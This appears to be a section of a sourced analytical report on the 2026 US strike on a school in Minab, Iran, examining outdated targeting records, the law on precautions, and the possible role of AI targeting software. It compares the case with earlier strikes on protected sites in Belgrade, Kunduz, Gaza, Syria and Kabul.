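GAO mainly criticized how DIA consulted the people who would use MARS. Many of them did not know how DIA was using their feedback, and the agency had no full plan for involving them. GAO recommended that DIA write one, and closed the recommendation as implemented after DIA did so in June 2021. The closure doesn't show that MARS worked or that MIDB had been retired. The auditors examined the risks of building MARS and DIA's dealings with users, but they did not sample MIDB to see how many records were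 wrong. Their findings are also too old to show which system held the records for the 2026 strikes on Iran.

### What the law requires

The legal test applies to a place as it is at the time of the attack. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile store usually meets both conditions. If the same building now holds fishing nets, it normally meets neither, even if it is still recorded as a missile store.

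Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, so it does not bind them as a treaty. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contains a similar definition. The US government reads that definition more broadly than most governments do. In the no-strike instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff refer to places that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", and critics object that "war-sustaining" can extend to parts of an ordinary economy, such as oil exports. A working primary school is civilian on either reading.

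Article 52 also requires planners who are unsure whether a school, home or place of worship is in military use to presume that it is not. Earlier versions of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but the July 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available shows that they are military objectives.

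The presumption does little to protect a building whose record is out of date. If the record says "naval missile storage", the building appears to be a military objective, so a planner who doesn't know it is a school or a cooperative has no doubt to resolve. In this situation, it matters more whether the planner was required to look for newer information.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that it is. The ICRC considers the duty to verify part of customary law. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise tell US forces that the law of war requires them to take all feasible precautions to ensure that they target only legitimate military objects. Even if vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional, a commander who skips it still has to confirm the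 target in some other way.

Most of the legal argument is therefore about the word "feasible". The Joint Chiefs define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible given all the humanitarian and military circumstances and the information reasonably available at the time. An officer could argue that an approved record in the national database was the information reasonably available, and that nobody can recheck everything during a war. An honest mistake after a reasonable check does not violate the law, even if civilians die.

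That argument is strongest for a missile launcher that might move within the hour and much weaker for a building that has been on a list for years. Staff had time to check the building before the war, and they could normally get a recent satellite picture, since the force must already have one less than 90 days old for its collateral damage estimate. For the imagined compound, the legal question would be why nobody had used that picture to check the target as well as the houses around it.

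## What went wrong in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city about 25 km from the Strait of Hormuz. About 160 people died, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Officials who know the early findings of a US inquiry say the intelligence behind the strike still labelled it as military. US forces normally have time to take a new picture of a building that has been in their files for years.

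The Pentagon had not released that inquiry by 26 November 2026, when O'Connor reviewed the war. The public's information comes mainly from satellite images, which anyone can check, and from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Named officials have said very little. The anonymous officials agree that the record was out of date but differ on what it contained, who knew, and how much the software mattered.

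### From naval base to school

The building's conversion into a school is the best-documented part of the case. The New York Times compared satellite images and found that a fence went up between the building and the base at some point from 2013 to 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, and in 2022 further walls cut off a neighbouring medical clinic from the buildings around it. Nobody has established exactly when classes began.

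The school kept some ties to the Guards. AP's (2026) reconstruction of the attack describes it as one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children of families close to the Guards or other state institutions. Some pupils were the children of officers on the base next door, and others were local children, in a city where most people belong to the Baluch minority. The pupils were civilians whoever their parents were, but the ties may matter for the database record. An entry naming the Guards as the building's owner could have stayed roughly accurate after 2016, even though an entry describing its earlier function would have become wrong.

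Analysts could have found the school in public sources. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that the school had its own website, and that archived copies place it next to the Guards' compound. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

### What the record said

People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA had coded the building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used that data to create the strike coordinates. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026), a Reuters report, cites similar sources for the outdated data.

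Accounts conflict over how the building was labelled. One person told the Post that the record listed it as a factory and that it was an approved target. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, calls it a military naval facility. Another of the Post's sources knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not say whether the missile had hit the school by mistake or officials had confused the school with the depot. The record may therefore have been right and the force may have attacked the wrong building. The evidence for a wrong label is stronger, because it comes from several people who knew the inquiry's findings, while the depot account came from someone who was unsure.

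No one has said publicly who should have corrected the record. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the job probably belonged to either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA, and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed them. Iran's navy had also never been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

It is also unclear how long the school had been on a target list, as distinct from the database. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was among them. A former senior defence official said it would be surprising if the site had not already been listed.

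### The 2019 note

According to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times report, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and flagged the change in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders who chose targets. The report adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

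A US official gave AP a similar account. The official said one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the information did not spread far enough between agencies and staffs to reach the people who developed targets. A source also told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes. These accounts may come from overlapping groups of officials, so they are weaker confirmation than three independent sources would be.

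The press accounts also leave out what the analyst did. In a letter to the defense secretary, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote that the analyst had "raised concerns" and asked why the Pentagon had ignored them. That goes further than the press accounts. If the analyst typed a comment into a tool that targeting staff never opened, the main failure was the missing connection between the two systems. If the analyst told colleagues that the target was wrong, then somebody decided to do nothing. Only the analyst's note and any messages about it could show which happened.

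The Los Angeles Times reported that staff reviewed the building several times after 2016 but never corrected the record. According to the New York Times, the images used for the strike were seven years old, which dates them to about 2019. By then the building had had its own entrances for about three years, and the play area had been visible on Google Earth since at least 2017. Images from 2019 should therefore have shown signs of a school, so their age alone does not explain the error unless they were of poor quality or showed only part of the site. A more likely explanation, from Albergotti's sources, is that officials failed to recognise subtle changes in the pictures.

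### Warnings and vetting before the war

The most serious allegation, which CNN reported in July, is that in the weeks or days before the strike, senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen's follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats the main claims. Two of the sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'* quotes the warning that the intelligence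 "needed to be re-vetted".

No named official has confirmed this, and the reports omit details that affect what it means. It isn't clear whether the school's own record carried a warning or the warnings covered Iranian targets in general. If hundreds of old records carried the same alert, commanders couldn't have used it to tell which few were wrong. They would still have known that the list as a whole was unreliable, and they could have postponed strikes on the targets with the oldest records. It is also unclear whether the alerts appeared because the intelligence had passed the maximum age that each command must set. If so, a commander who clicked past an alert without removing the target broke the rule that such targets come off the list.

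The evidence on vetting, the optional check by the intelligence agencies, is also incomplete. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish whether it asked for formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the paper that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. But three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. The warnings reported by CNN also suggest this. The agencies could also have approved the site years earlier, in which case both accounts would be true and no agency would have looked at it recently.

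The Times reported that officers are expected to check old DIA data against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose work the inquiry has also examined. The check evidently did not expose the error, but it is unknown whether someone did it badly or no one did it at all. The name of the officer who approved the target is also unknown. A former official said approval usually comes from a three-star commander, or someone higher if the target is sensitive.

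### The morning of the strike

The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Hundreds of children were in the school when the news reached Minab, and staff began phoning parents to collect them. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

Accounts of the time of the strike differ. The provincial governor said 10:45. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said she was in the yard with her preschool class at around 11:16 when the first missile hit the steps, and that a second hit the building less than a minute later. Airwars (2026) collected her account and a news report that gives 11:20 for the first missile. The later times are more likely, because a father told the Post that he received a call at about 11:10, reached the school ten minutes later, and was waiting at the door when the explosion threw him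 backwards.

The number of missiles is uncertain. Airwars counts at least two, Iran's education ministry said three, and AP could not verify any figure. Amnesty International (2026) found that a weapon struck the school directly and that 12 other structures in the neighbouring Guards compound were also hit, so a single stray missile is an unlikely explanation. AP counted at least five damaged buildings in satellite images.

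The public evidence that the missiles were American is strong but partly circumstantial. Eight munitions experts who watched a video for the Post identified a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video showing the same thing, ProPublica reports. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. The video does not show the missile that hit the school, but the school and the base came under attack at about the same time.

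Leaks from inside the military support this. CNN's sources said that within a week, the first two stages of the standard battle damage assessment had indicated US responsibility. Reuters reported on 5 March that an internal inquiry had reached the same view.

President Donald Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the strike. His claim stemmed from an early US intelligence assessment that analysts almost immediately dismissed, according to Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. In June he still said, "I don't think it was us." In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but suggested without evidence that pictures of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

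Other officials have come closer to admitting responsibility but have not done so. The US military said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guards' base. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. When The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran, Cooper denied that US weapons were involved in "the other 38", a denial that left out Minab, according to a separate Airwars (2026) record.

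### How many people died

Iranian officials produced the first victim counts during an internet blackout, when foreign investigators could not reach the site. Airwars later tried to match each victim to independent sources.

| Who counted | Date | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities | Early March 2026 | 168 | At least 110 |
| Iranian officials, as cited in US news reports | March to July 2026 | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
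| Prosecutor of Minab county | 9 April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 8 October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |

The early Iranian figures contain errors. According to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead pupils but gave a breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120. CNN and The New Arab attribute a toll of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media, but this appears to be a mistake, since the other accounts give 168 as the total death toll.

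Iran's prosecutor cut the official toll by 12 after forensic work. The lower figure includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. Iran used the deaths heavily in its propaganda, and its football team wore pins with the number 168 at the World Cup, but the prosecutor's reduction makes it less likely that the later count was deliberately inflated.

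Airwars identified by name all 157 people in its minimum death count and grouped siblings and parents into families. All 123 children were 13 or younger. AP reported in July that Airwars's upper estimate was 168, so its count, the most careful independent one, overlaps with the first official count. At least 95 people were injured.

### Did AI cause it?

Two accounts of the software's role circulated within weeks. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the base in Minab would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to ordinary human failure in wartime.

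The Washington Post described a larger role for the software. Its sources said that Maven suggested targets and issued precise coordinates for them during planning for Iran. The Times reported that officers created the school's coordinates from the DIA's data. Both accounts can be true if officers worked inside Maven with records that analysts had written earlier, but neither paper established whether Maven suggested the school as a target.

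The argument revived in September 2026, when Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unreleased review. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists three contributing causes from that report: outdated intelligence, reduced civilian-harm staffing and reliance on Palantir's AI system. Chennamkulath adds an incorrect classification of the site and compressed timelines. A French trade site, in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, also reports "excessive use" of Maven. The IBTimes and French headlines overstate the findings by presenting the software as the cause, when the review reportedly named it as one of several. All three articles draw on Bloomberg, so they count as one source.

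Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's Claude model was running inside Maven at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..." (The Next Web, June).

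The two sides are partly answering different questions. Albergotti's sources were explaining how a school came to be labelled as a military site, which resulted from choices people made, or failed to make, between about 2016 and 2019. No evidence suggests that an AI system wrote the label. "Over-reliance" concerns what happened in 2026, when staff may have trusted what the screen displayed without checking further. Palantir's software could have made that more likely even while working as designed, for example by ranking a site highly without showing the age of its record. Former officials told O'Connor that, across the war as a whole, the systems largely performed as programmed but the people behind them may not have kept up.

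Other evidence that critics cite against Maven has little bearing on this case. Air Force Times reports Pentagon data in which the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, the system was correct less than 30% of the time. These figures measure how well software recognises objects in pictures. In Minab, the force knew the location of the building it meant to hit but was wrong about what the building was for.

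The system's internal logs could settle much of the dispute. They would show whether the school entered the target list from an old war plan or a Maven suggestion, whether the age warning appeared on the approving officer's screen, and how long each reviewer spent on the file. The Pentagon may already have some of this information, since investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it has published none of it.

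### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

In late 2022, at Congress's direction, the Pentagon created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help US forces avoid killing civilians. The office's work included updating the no-strike lists. When Pete Hegseth became defense secretary, he cut the office sharply and the updating stopped, according to Wes Bryant, who had led its assessments of civilian harm since 2024. "They have no budget," Bryant said of the remaining staff in an account carried by TribLIVE. Central Command's spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person on the mission but would not give a number.

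A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The cuts may explain why nobody caught the error in 2025 or early 2026, but they cannot explain how it arose, because the record was already wrong years before Hegseth took office. Bryant himself said that when he worked at the Pentagon, it was well known there that the no-strike list was out of date.

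It is hard to judge whether the office would have caught the mistake. Analysts should look for protected places around existing targets first, so the naval base would have led them to that part of Minab, where a careful search of public sources would have turned up the school. But no report says that the office had begun work on southern Iran or planned to, and its staff could not have checked a whole country at once.

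The shortage of targeting specialists goes back years. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Was the strike unlawful?

Nobody has produced evidence that Iran was using the school for military purposes, so on the public evidence it was still a protected civilian building. Hegseth alleged on 10 March that Iranian forces fired missiles from schools and hospitals, but when the Post asked for evidence, his office referred the paper back to his remarks. Cooper said the school stood on an active missile base, but that would not change the school's protected status. A base next to a school can be a lawful target, but attackers must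 weigh the danger to the school when they strike the base.

The main legal question is whether US forces did everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published on 12 March, argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed they had not. Amnesty International reached the same conclusion six days later and called for those responsible to be held accountable. Just Security, a website on law and national security, contrasts the visible signs that the site was a school with its military label, and notes that officers reportedly did not check the DIA's data against current images.

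All three published before CNN reported the bypassed warnings, which strengthen their case if the reports are accurate. An official database is much harder to defend as the best information available after a warning that it is old and needs checking. The targets of the opening strikes also came from preselected lists, and the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent thousands of hours identifying sites. The planners may have had to check thousands of sites with too few analysts, and the "feasible" standard allows for that. But the United States chose the day the war began, so it was partly responsible for any shortage of time.

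Breaking the duty to take precautions makes the state responsible, but does not by itself make anyone a war criminal. A court would need to find that a person meant to attack civilians or, on the broader view that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took, acted recklessly. No public evidence suggests that anyone in the US chain of command knew the building was a school and attacked it anyway. Whether anyone was reckless would depend partly on who saw the bypassed warnings and what was in them.

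UN-backed experts cited possible US war crimes in the strikes on Iran, Chennamkulath's newspaper reported on 17 September 2026. IBTimes UK went further in a picture caption of the school, saying the UN had found that the United States committed war crimes. The word "possible" matters because US investigators are the ones who could establish what individual officers knew, and their work remains secret.

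### The unpublished inquiry

Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported by 12 March that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Lawmakers say he submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command, which ran the strikes under investigation, has held the report since then.

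As of early July, the military also had not ordered the third stage of a battle damage assessment, which is routine after a notable strike. In that stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the images and other intelligence on what happened. CNN's sources suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had undermined Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. The sources also said Central Command had restricted access to the interviews, which might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets avoid similar mistakes.

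A US official offered another explanation, saying that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible error. That is plausible, since much of what happened predates the war, but it does not explain why the military could not release a short unclassified account in the meantime. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

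Members of Congress have repeatedly asked about the strike. In March, more than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the school attack as a war crime. On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, demanded the findings within a week, along with a plan to prevent a repeat. They noted that the reported toll would make it the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, when a strike on a shelter in Iraq killed more than 400 people. In a letter on 24 July, Kaine asked what formal procedures let analysts report doubts about a target and how staff then review that target, and he requested answers by 14 August.

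Some Republicans want the findings too. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. Hegseth said the Pentagon would release it "when the appropriate time is right". Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to WilmerHale's "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026). From January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the report.

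## Were earlier strikes caused by bad records of the same kind?

The Pentagon's Minab inquiry remains secret, but governments and the United Nations have published findings on several earlier strikes that killed civilians or hit protected buildings. None of these accounts involves AI, so they give some idea of how often lists and records fail when people do the matching themselves.

### Belgrade, 1999

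On 7 May 1999, during NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav army. That July, CIA director Tenet explained the mistake to a House committee (*CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, 1999).

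The CIA knew the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but an air strike needs coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer looked for the building on three maps, the newest from 1997, and none showed it. The officer then worked out a position by intersection and resection, techniques soldiers learn for estimating the location of distant objects. The resulting position was about 300 metres off, where the embassy stood.

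CIA staff discussed the proposed target at three meetings without asking how the officer had located it. The file they forwarded contained no warning that the position was an estimate, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff treated it as established. The CIA did not normally prepare target files on its own and had no written procedure for doing so.

Staff checked several databases for embassies, hospitals and schools near the coordinates. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that included it still placed it at its old site, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building. A 1997 intelligence report gave the right address, but it was about something else and nobody copied the address into a database. The check on the target's own position was circular, because reviewers compared the coordinates in the file with coordinates that an analyst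 had entered from the same estimate.

Belgrade therefore involved two bad records. The directorate's position was wrong from the day the officer calculated it, and the embassy's address was out of date. The embassy would probably not have been bombed if either record had been right. A correct position for the directorate would have sent the aircraft to a different building, and the check for protected places would have exposed the mistake if the embassy's address had been current. Outdated entries for protected places can remain uncorrected for years because they matter only once something else has gone wrong.

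Tenet told the committee that nobody can keep databases current for every city in the world, and that analysts build them to catalogue "targets not non-targets". He is right on the first point, but by mid-April NATO was bombing one country and could have checked the embassies in its capital. His proposed remedies included asking other governments where their buildings are. He also admitted that managers had long treated database upkeep as a low priority and cut it first when money was short.

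One officer nearly stopped the strike. He heard about the target by chance and remembered seeing information that put the directorate a block away. On 4 May he phoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found evidence that supported him, but he left for a training course without passing it on. When he got back on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list and called again, but the aircraft were already on their way. According to Tenet, the people in Naples thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate.

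### Kunduz, 2015

A correct entry might have saved the Belgrade embassy, but it did not protect a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, had given US officials the correct coordinates of its trauma centre there, and staff had put them on the no-strike list. On 3 October 2015 an AC-130U gunship, an aircraft that circles a target and fires cannon from its side, attacked the hospital for half an hour.

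U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* is based on interviews with more than 65 witnesses. It reports that the aircrew was supporting Afghan troops and US special forces, who wanted it to attack a building the Taliban controlled. The hospital, about 400 metres away, roughly matched the description the crew had received, and the crew fired on it. Both the crew and the ground commander believed it was the Taliban building.

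The no-strike list didn't help because the crew had no ready access to it. The gunship took off 69 minutes earlier than planned, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), and on the way a communications system failed, cutting off updates from several headquarters. Press Herald reported that General Joseph Votel, who released the findings as head of Central Command, said that because of the short notice nobody had loaded the list into the aircraft's systems. The military now requires crews to load it before take-off.

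That remedy works only if somebody checks the point where the weapon is actually aimed against the no-strike list. The usual check would have cleared the Taliban building, which wasn't protected, without revealing that the gunship was aiming at the hospital. A moving map that marks protected buildings could be used to check the actual aim point.

Information about the hospital also travelled slowly during the attack. The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff started calling US officials at about 2:19, and the special forces commander halted the attack at about 2:38, after a chain of relayed messages. The investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later raised the toll to 42. The investigators also identified 16 service members whose conduct might deserve disciplinary or administrative action. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken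 the law of armed conflict, but that no one had committed a war crime because the errors were unintentional.

### Gaza, 2024

A no-strike record can also cover something that moves, such as an aid convoy on a particular night. On 1 April 2024 Israeli strikes killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen, a food charity, in three vehicles on Gaza's coast road. The charity had agreed the journey with the unit of Israel's defence ministry that coordinates civilian activity in Gaza. Its request named the vehicles and the route and included photographs of the staff.

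Australia appointed Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine the case because one of the dead was Australian. His report for the Australian Government, *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), traces what happened to this plan. The army's Southern Command had an operations order for the delivery, but it dealt mostly with the jetty where the food came ashore. The details of the convoy's movements were in an annex sent separately some hours later. Neither the brigade watching the convoy nor its drone operators knew these details. Binskin could not determine whether the annex had failed to reach the right people or they had not read it in full.

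A drone operator saw a locally hired guard on one of the trucks fire into the air, and the brigade's officers took this as a sign that Hamas had hijacked the aid. While the convoy was at the warehouse, they asked to attack the escort vehicles. Their superiors refused because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks, and the division commander ordered no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. When the escort vehicles drove off, brigade staff decided the situation had changed and struck three vehicles within four minutes. The charity's logos were on the roofs, but the drone operators couldn't see them in the dark.

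The vehicles were not on the cleared route. Israeli investigators told Binskin that they discovered this only later and that it had played no part in the strike. This is plausible, since the brigade did not have the route.

It is harder to say whether the plan would have saved the convoy if the brigade had read it. The plan listed the vehicles, so officers could have recognised them, but it did not mention armed guards, whom the coordinating unit said it would have refused to allow. An officer who was sure of a hijacking could have dismissed the plan. Binskin thought a direct line to the aid workers would probably have cleared up the confusion. The brigade did ask the coordinating unit about the gunmen, but the question had to go through the charity's US headquarters and a WhatsApp message, and the exchange apparently continued after the attack.

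The army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three. The IDF's public statement, *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024), attributed the incident to mistaken identification and serious breaches of the army's procedures. It did not mention that the plan had failed to reach the brigade, which came out in later interviews. Binskin had no powers of investigation, and his account relies heavily on what the Israeli army chose to show him, though this included 90 minutes of unedited drone video.

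### Syria's notification list

In Kunduz and Gaza the attackers said they did not know what they were hitting. In Syria, hospitals came under attack after the UN had sent their coordinates to Russia, the government's main ally.

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, set up the system in 2014. Aid groups could volunteer the locations of their hospitals, schools and warehouses, and OCHA passed them to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition. It did not send them directly to armed opposition groups. It also did not send them directly to the Syrian government, because it expected Russia to pass them on. After repeated attacks on listed sites, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a board of inquiry to examine seven incidents in the north-west. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reproduces long extracts from the board's summary.

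One of the incidents involved a health centre in the village of Rakaya Sijneh. OCHA emailed its coordinates to Russia in January 2019, and the board found that they were accurate. On 3 May an explosion about 15 metres away damaged the building badly enough to close it. Syria's government had told the UN that terrorists had taken over every health facility in the province and turned them into arms depots and prisons. The board found nothing to support this at Rakaya, where staff were treating patients when the strike came. The board considered it "highly probable" that the Syrian government was responsible but did not have enough evidence to make a firm finding.

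It used the same words about Syria or its allies for three other sites, and called their responsibility for a fifth "plausible", according to a count in The Garden Island. Opposition fighters probably fired on a sixth site, a Palestinian refugee camp near Aleppo. They would not have had the camp's coordinates, since OCHA didn't share its list with them. When Guterres sent the summary to the Security Council, he said the parties had failed in their duty to avoid listed sites, UN News (2020) reported.

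The list also contained errors. A New York Times investigation, reprinted as Asharq Al-Awsat's *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, found that one aid group had given the wrong locations for 14 of its 19 sites. A pharmacist had logged the coordinates, and OCHA, which did not verify entries at the time, did not question them for eight months. Another hospital's entry pointed to an unrelated building about 765 metres away. Russia's UN ambassador said his country had received 12 false coordinates in July 2019 alone. Some of his claims proved false, but the real mistakes made it easier for Russia to dismiss the whole list.

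Bad coordinates can't explain the general pattern, however. The reporters identified 182 listed sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them, all hospitals or clinics, between April and the end of the year. The Century Foundation reported that some officials and activists began to wonder whether the attackers were using the list to find hospitals. A health official in Idlib said the bombing had become more precise since his staff shared their coordinates. Other aid workers assumed that Russian and Syrian forces could find hospitals without the list, and nobody has shown that they used it. Several groups kept sending coordinates, hoping that commanders could not later claim in court that they hadn't known.

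The board criticised OCHA's guidance, which did not require governments to confirm that they had received an entry or to accept that a site was humanitarian. The campaign group Syria Justice and Accountability Centre argued in *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* that the inquiry still overlooked the UN's own role. From September 2019 OCHA mapped each entry, sent it back to the aid group to confirm, and asked the warring parties to acknowledge it. These steps should reduce the number of wrong coordinates, but they do little to stop an attacker who has the right ones and fires anyway.

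### Old reports in the war against Islamic State

The closest parallels to Minab come from the US-led air war in Iraq and Syria. Khan (2021), a New York Times reporter, obtained 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of alleged civilian casualties there and visited more than 100 strike sites, some of them in Afghanistan.

In March 2017 US forces struck four places in the Syrian town of Tabqa and killed at least ten civilians. Two of the places were supposed Islamic State headquarters. A military review found that the intelligence on each was a single report, which was months old because commanders had identified the buildings early and then waited for allied ground troops to advance. Staff had taken one of the buildings off a restricted list because they judged that only Islamic State used it, although its file warned that the evidence for this was "insufficient".

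Khan found that staff had also wrongly removed a school, a bakery and a hospital from no-strike lists. In February 2017 they removed a correctly listed hospital in Mosul because they believed that civilians had left the area. Analysts had seen pictures of children at the site a week before the attack, and planners decided that striking at night would deal with the problem. The bombs killed four civilians and injured six.

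### Kabul, 2021

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the US evacuation, killed ten civilians, seven of them children, but the mistake behind it did not come from a stored record.

Three days earlier, a suicide attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US troops and more than 100 Afghans at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, described what followed in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Intelligence pointed to a compound in the city and suggested that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. US forces flew up to six drones over the compound, and at 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla pulled in. Over the next eight hours, US forces followed the car and saw men collect a bag, unload jugs and later fill the boot with what the forces took for explosives. At 4:53 p.m. a missile hit the car in a courtyard about three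 kilometres from the airport.

The record of the compound seems to have been accurate, since militants fired rockets from it at the airport the next day. But the car had no connection to the militants. It matched a description that must have fitted many cars in Kabul, and once the team suspected it, each stop looked like part of a plot. Lieutenant General Said, the Air Force inspector general, told reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence. In remarks published by Janes, he said the failure was in linking it to a particular house and car. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of his classified report, attributes the strike to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for existing beliefs. Said found no breach of the law of war.

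An audit of the target database would not have prevented this strike, though better reference data might have helped a little. At one point the car stopped at a site that included an office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid group. McKenzie said "we now know" this, which implies that the team did not know it on the day. A label on the map might have made someone doubt the theory, or the team might have seen the office as cover, given how it interpreted everything else.

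### How much harm comes from misidentification?

In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis report for the US Joint Staff, the analyst Larry Lewis described two main ways in which forces kill civilians. In collateral damage, they attack a real enemy and also hit people nearby, while in misidentification they mistake civilians for the enemy. Lewis reported that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. CNA (2018), the research organisation he worked for, estimated that it accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused there.

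In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) quotes a similar finding from a study of more than 2,000 incidents, but gives it as half of all *incidents* in Afghanistan. The two measures can differ widely, because one airstrike may kill dozens of people and a checkpoint shooting only one.

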